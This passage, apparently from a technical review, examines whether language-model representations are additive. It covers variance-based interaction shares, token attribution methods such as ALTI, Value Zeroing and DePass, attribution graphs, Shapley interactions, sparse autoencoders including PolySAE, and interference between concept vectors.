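How additive a model appears can depend on how the dimensions are scaled. Before measuring additivity, Uselis and colleagues restrict the vectors to the directions their probes use, then rescale them so that the variance is equal in every direction. In their example, artificial vectors contain one strong factor, plus noise where the second factor should be. An additive formula explains 99% of the variance in these vectors before rescaling and 56% afterwards. Their image models' scores of 40% to 60% are therefore not comparable with the timers' 90%. Uselis and colleagues also include interactions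 among all the factors at once, and they do not average over many images of the same combination. For nouns and verbs, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation changed the interaction share by less than half a percentage point.

### Variance and behaviour

A share of variance weights every direction equally, whether or not later layers use it. Comparing the last layer's vectors with the model's output scores gives a small test of how much this matters. When Houghton and colleagues repeated their analysis on the output scores, the interaction share changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. The class effect for nouns and verbs changed more, rising from 4.9% to 12.3% in BabyLM 1.3B, so the output matrix must amplify the class direction.

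For the timers, the gap between geometry and behaviour is much wider. Zhang and Marin-Llobet compared texts that switch language every three sentences with texts that switch every four. When the timer stands at 2, the next sentence changes language only in the three-sentence texts. In all ten models, the log-odds of a continuation in the other language were higher in those texts, and the difference was 1.8 to 4.1 larger than when the timer stood at 1. An untrained model showed the opposite pattern.

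Shifting a hidden state along the additive direction from 1 to 2 was enough to change a probe's reading, but it changed these log-odds by less than 0.03 on average in every model, about a hundredth as much.

Behaviour can also be non-additive even when the scores behind it are additive. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task that requires it. The interaction between fact and task accounted for about 4% of the variance early in pretraining, 10% later, and 21% to 23% after post-training. The paper treats this as evidence against a single store of facts that serves all tasks equally.

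Some interaction would appear even with such a store, because probabilities cannot exceed one. Suppose a well-known fact adds 4 to the score of the right answer, an easy task also adds 4, and the only alternative has a score of 0.

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact | −0.69 | −0.02 |
| Well-known fact | −0.02 | −0.0003 |

The table gives the log-probabilities of the right answer. Knowing the fact well adds 0.67 to the log-probability in the hard task but only 0.02 in the easy one, where the model already gave the right answer a probability close to 1. The interaction share is 31%, although the scores themselves are exactly additive.

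## What attribution methods and sparse dictionaries assume about addition

An interaction share can be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so measuring it can show that a representation is not additive. Several popular interpretability tools cannot show this, because they express whatever they analyse as a sum. Attribution methods split a vector or an output score into one part per token or component, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuild a vector from a few dictionary entries. An additive result from such a tool may therefore be an artifact of the tool.

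### From attention weights to whole layers

The simplest attribution method takes a head's attention weight aᵢⱼ as the contribution of token j to position i. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* instead measures the length of the vector the head adds for that token, ‖aᵢⱼvⱼ‖. The two measures gave different results in BERT. Its heads put much of their weight on the separator token that ends each passage, but that token's value vector tended to be shorter when its attention weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. Frequent words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones.

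Later methods cover more of the layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) splits the output of attention, residual connection and normalisation together into one vector per token. The split is exact because it uses the attention weights and the σ that the model computed for that text. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, turn these vectors into percentages with a method called ALTI. If y is the whole output and Tⱼ the part from token j, the contribution of token j is

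cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tₖ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For the vector (3, 2) from the example with "Liber" and "tarian", leaving out normalisation, the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the contributions are 60% and 40%. ALTI then multiplies the tables of contributions from successive layers to trace the output back to the input. It leaves out the MLPs, so it misses the neuron in that example that fires only when both tokens contribute.

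*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which includes the MLP and does not assume that contributions add. It sets one token's value vector to zero in every head, keeps the attention weights the same, runs the rest of the layer and measures how much the output changes. The test sentences included "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where the missing verb has to agree with "pictures". Value Zeroing gave cue words like "pictures" more importance than the other layer-by-layer measures did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

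Removing tokens one at a time counts an interaction more than once. For example, if a and b are bits, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1. Removing either bit lowers the output to 0, so each has an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output.

### Dividing the MLP's output

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, write BERT's vector for a token as an exact sum of four terms:

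e = i + h + f + c

Here i comes from the input embedding, h from all the attention heads, f from all the MLPs and c from the biases. Given the attention weights, h splits further into one part per source token in each layer, but f does not. Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map to each MLP, which left 30% to 60% of the variance in its output unexplained. By a measure in which the four terms' shares add up to 1, f accounted for at least 0.4 of the vector in most layers, while h never exceeded 0.3 on average. The four terms are not independent, because each contains factors of 1/σ that depend on the whole vector.

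To divide f among tokens, a method needs a rule for sharing out each neuron's activation. Suppose the tokens contribute s₁, s₂ and so on to a neuron's input, and S is the total. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, replace the activation function g with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct activation at S. Token j then receives sⱼ g(S)/S. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, use integrated gradients, which add up each input's effect while all inputs grow together from zero to their actual values. For a single neuron with g(0) = 0, this is the same rule:

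sⱼ ∫₀¹ g′(tS) dt = sⱼ g(S)/S

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang et al., 2025) uses a softmax instead, so token j receives the share exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) of the activation. The rules can disagree, for example when a ReLU neuron without a bias receives 3 from one token and −1 from another, so that its activation is 2.

| Rule | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or integrated gradients | 3 | −1 | 2 |
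| Softmax shares | 1.96 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Shapley value (average effect over both orders of adding the tokens) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Removing each token in turn | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Three of the rules split the activation into parts that sum to it exactly, but they differ on whether the second token raised or lowered it. So an exact sum doesn't show that each part is what its token would contribute independently.

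The straight-line and softmax rules also fail to capture suppression. In the example with "Liber" and "tarian", neuron B would have an activation of 2 without "Liber", but "Liber" reduces it to zero. Because the activation is zero, both rules assign zero to every token.

These methods can still find influential tokens. Hong and colleagues gave models questions together with false information, then used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to an "untruthful" direction and masked them. On one set of questions, the false information had lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 10%, and masking raised it to 43%. An earlier method, which applies a probe to each token's own vector, raised it to 26%. DePass did better than this method in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Kobayashi and colleagues found that MLPs often strengthen the links between pieces of a word and between words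 in a fixed expression, which fits the evidence that early MLPs help to recognise split words and names.

Integrated gradients remain in use. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares them with methods that learn which components to mask. *IG-Lens* (2026) uses them to divide the next token's probability exactly among layers. The method applies only the final normalisation, output matrix and softmax to hidden states that the model has already computed, so the calculation leaves out the attention and MLP computations that produced those states.

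### Attribution graphs

Many recent analyses trace learned features instead of whole tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLPs with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from the residual stream. For each text, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their observed values. The input to a feature t is then exactly a sum over earlier features, tokens and error terms:

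hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of source s and wₛₜ is the strength of all linear paths from s to t. Each term becomes an edge in an attribution graph. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for other models.

The sum gives only the input to feature t. The feature is active only if this input exceeds a threshold, so a feature that needs two sources to reach its threshold acts as an AND. A graph can therefore describe a non-additive computation even though the contributions along its edges add.

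When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the model's top next token stayed the same in about half of the test cases. For an individual graph, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in, so the outputs match the original model's exactly. They would match whatever features the transcoder had learned, so the researchers also changed features in the original model and checked whether later features responded as expected from the graph. The responses mostly matched the expected direction and pattern.

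Holding attention fixed can remove the most interesting part of a computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but no reason why the model attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, find the reason by splitting the attention score. If feature p has activation aₚ and direction dₚ at the current position, and feature k has aₖ and dₖ at the source, their pair contributes

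aₚ aₖ dₚᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

to the score, before scaling. The score is a sum of such terms, but each is a product of two features and so an interaction between two positions. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", only in the calculation of the scores, the model predicted common aunt names instead. Their method does not yet automatically identify competition between positions, which arises in the softmax. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also treat the question of why a head attends where it does as central to finding circuits.

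A large contribution may also be unrelated to the task. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace the output score backwards while holding attention weights and neuron activations fixed. They tested this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". Earlier work had identified the heads involved in this task. First-layer components received a lot of credit, but they received about as much on matched sentences without the task, so their contribution was roughly constant. The known heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched sentences. Without this comparison, the first-layer components would have looked important for choosing "Alice".

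### Measuring interactions between tokens

A different approach is to measure the interaction directly. Let v(a, b) be the model's output when both tokens are present, v(a) and v(b) the outputs with only one of them, and v(∅) the output with neither. The interaction is

v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

The interaction between the two tokens is 1 for the AND neuron and 0 for the additive function (a + b)/2. The Shapley value is ½ for each token in both cases, because it divides an interaction equally among the tokens involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. Per-token scores alone therefore cannot distinguish an additive function from an AND.

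*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the general formula, which has one term for every subset of the inputs. Twenty tokens have more than a million subsets, and according to *SPEX* (2025), a general framework for interactions becomes impractical at about 20 tokens. The SPEX method finds interactions in longer inputs. Measures of interaction also need checking, because *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) points out that some include part of an interaction in the scores for individual inputs.

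These interactions depend on the scale used to measure the output, as in the earlier example where the log-odds were additive but the probabilities were not. They also describe only the output, so a large interaction between tokens doesn't show where in the model it arises.

### Duplicate and missing features in SAEs

An SAE rebuilds a vector as

x̂ = b + Σₖ zₖ dₖ

where zₖ is the activation of dictionary entry k and dₖ its direction. An entry always adds the same direction, whatever other entries are active.

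The duplicate entries that Wattenberg and Viégas predict under additive matrix binding can mislead attempts to steer a model. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token through a matrix A, and v is the direction for toxic language. The next layer's vectors contain v when the current token is toxic and Av when the previous one was. A probe trained on a harmless word after a toxic one will detect Av, but the model's next word may depend more on v, so removing Av might have little effect even though the probe was accurate. One could test for duplicates by fitting A to some pairs of features and using it to predict the rest.

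Conversely, an SAE may miss combinations, or find directions that nobody can interpret. The binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt studied record which pair an item belongs to, so a tag has meaning only in relation to the other item with a matching tag. But a missing entry for a combination is not always a failure, as the transformer with additive addresses illustrates.

### A decoder with product terms

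PolySAE lets dictionary entries interact. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder, which computes the activations z, but add products of two and three activations to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

The symbol ⊗ stands for all products of the entries, as in a tensor product. In the main example, "Starbucks", an ordinary decoder can only add a "star" direction to a "coffee" direction or use a separate entry for the company, while PolySAE can add a third direction when both features are active.

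With 16,384 entries, storing a direction for every pair would take far too many parameters. PolySAE therefore first forms a small number of weighted sums of the activations, 64 for GPT-2, then squares and cubes them. For two features, one squared sum is

(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² = u₁²z₁² + u₂²z₂² + 2u₁u₂z₁z₂

Only the last of the decoder's extra terms describes an interaction between features. The squared terms let a single feature's contribution grow faster than its activation.

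Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three ordinary kinds of SAE on four language models. They used the activation of a single dictionary entry to classify texts by language, sentiment, profession and similar properties. PolySAE's F1 score was about 8 percentage points higher on average. The gain ranged from about 3 points in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, to nearly 12 in GPT-2 Small. When the classifier could use five entries, the average gain fell to about 5.5 points. Part of the single-entry gain therefore arises because PolySAE concentrates information in one entry, while an ordinary SAE spreads it over several.

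The reconstruction results are more relevant to additivity. If ordinary SAEs were missing large interactions, adding product terms should reduce the error. The error fell in three of the twelve comparisons, rose in seven and was unchanged in two, and all the changes were small. The higher F1 scores are therefore not evidence of interactions that ordinary SAEs cannot reconstruct. The results don't show that the models' vectors are additive either, because an ordinary SAE can also give a combination its own dictionary entry.

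Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the product terms only reflect how often features occur together. The strength of a pair's interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both features were active. This rules out a simple frequency effect, but random interaction weights would also give a correlation near zero. For the covariance of ordinary SAE features, the correlation was 0.82, which is unsurprising because features that are often active together tend to have a high covariance.

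Scoring the interactions gives better evidence that they are meaningful. GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of the stronger pairs matched a concept composed of the two features, and 12% scored above 0.9. Ratings for random pairs would be the natural comparison. In a steering test with 324 prompts, adding the directions for two features raised the rank of the intended word in 71% of cases. For example, "Canada" and "oil" led GPT-2 to name the Keystone XL pipeline. But the researchers added the two ordinary directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, not the direction for their product. The test therefore supports the features PolySAE learned but provides little evidence about the product terms.

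### Predicting errors from angles

Even an exactly additive vector can be hard to use if its parts overlap. Let v₁ and v₂ be unit vectors whose dot product is ρ, and let the model store z₁v₁ + z₂v₂. Taking the dot product with v₁ gives z₁ + ρz₂, so the reading of the first feature includes some of the second. A corrected readout can remove this error, but it multiplies noise by 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, which is a factor of 1.4 at 45° and 5.8 at 10°.

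Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, use this idea to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. They define the interference within a set of n vectors as

maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For two vectors, this measure of interference is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The first test used small transformers trained to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The models made more errors on commands whose parts interfered more, and differences in command length or in the training data did not explain this.

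They then tested two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They took one vector from the question about the author and another from the question about George Orwell's birth year, and included only cases in which Llama-3.2-3B could answer both. When they grouped the two-step questions by interference, accuracy correlated with interference at −0.855. Correlations across groups are usually stronger than correlations across single questions, but the measure also predicted individual errors better than the overall failure rate did. It also worked for facts in other languages, except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B.

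Llama's vectors clustered by kind of prompt, and the raw angles mostly reflected these clusters, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's mean before measuring the angles. They also used the residual stream directly instead of SAE features, which would have added further assumptions.

The results fit an additive representation with overlapping parts, since interference is different from an interaction term. But similar concepts might also be hard to combine for other reasons. The method doesn't measure the vector for the combined question, so it doesn't test whether that vector is a sum.

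### Controls for built-in sums

| Result | Why the tool could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Token contributions add up to the output | The method divides the output so that they do | Remove tokens separately and together, and let attention respond |
| Edges add up to a feature's input | The method holds attention and normalisation fixed | Change features in the original model |
| One component receives a large share | It may do so for every text | Use a matched text without the task |
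| A dictionary reconstructs the vectors well | It can have one entry per combination | Test whether an entry responds equally across the other factor's values |

Two sums from earlier experiments belong in this table. One is the exactly additive input that the Google DeepMind team obtained by freezing attention weights. The other is the sum of the contributions that Chughtai and colleagues found in the output scores.

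The method did not guarantee that the interaction between timers would be small, since its share was much larger when Zhang and Marin-Llobet shuffled the labels. Feng and Steinhardt's test could also have failed, because they let attention respond when they exchanged binding tags, and it did fail when they used random vectors.
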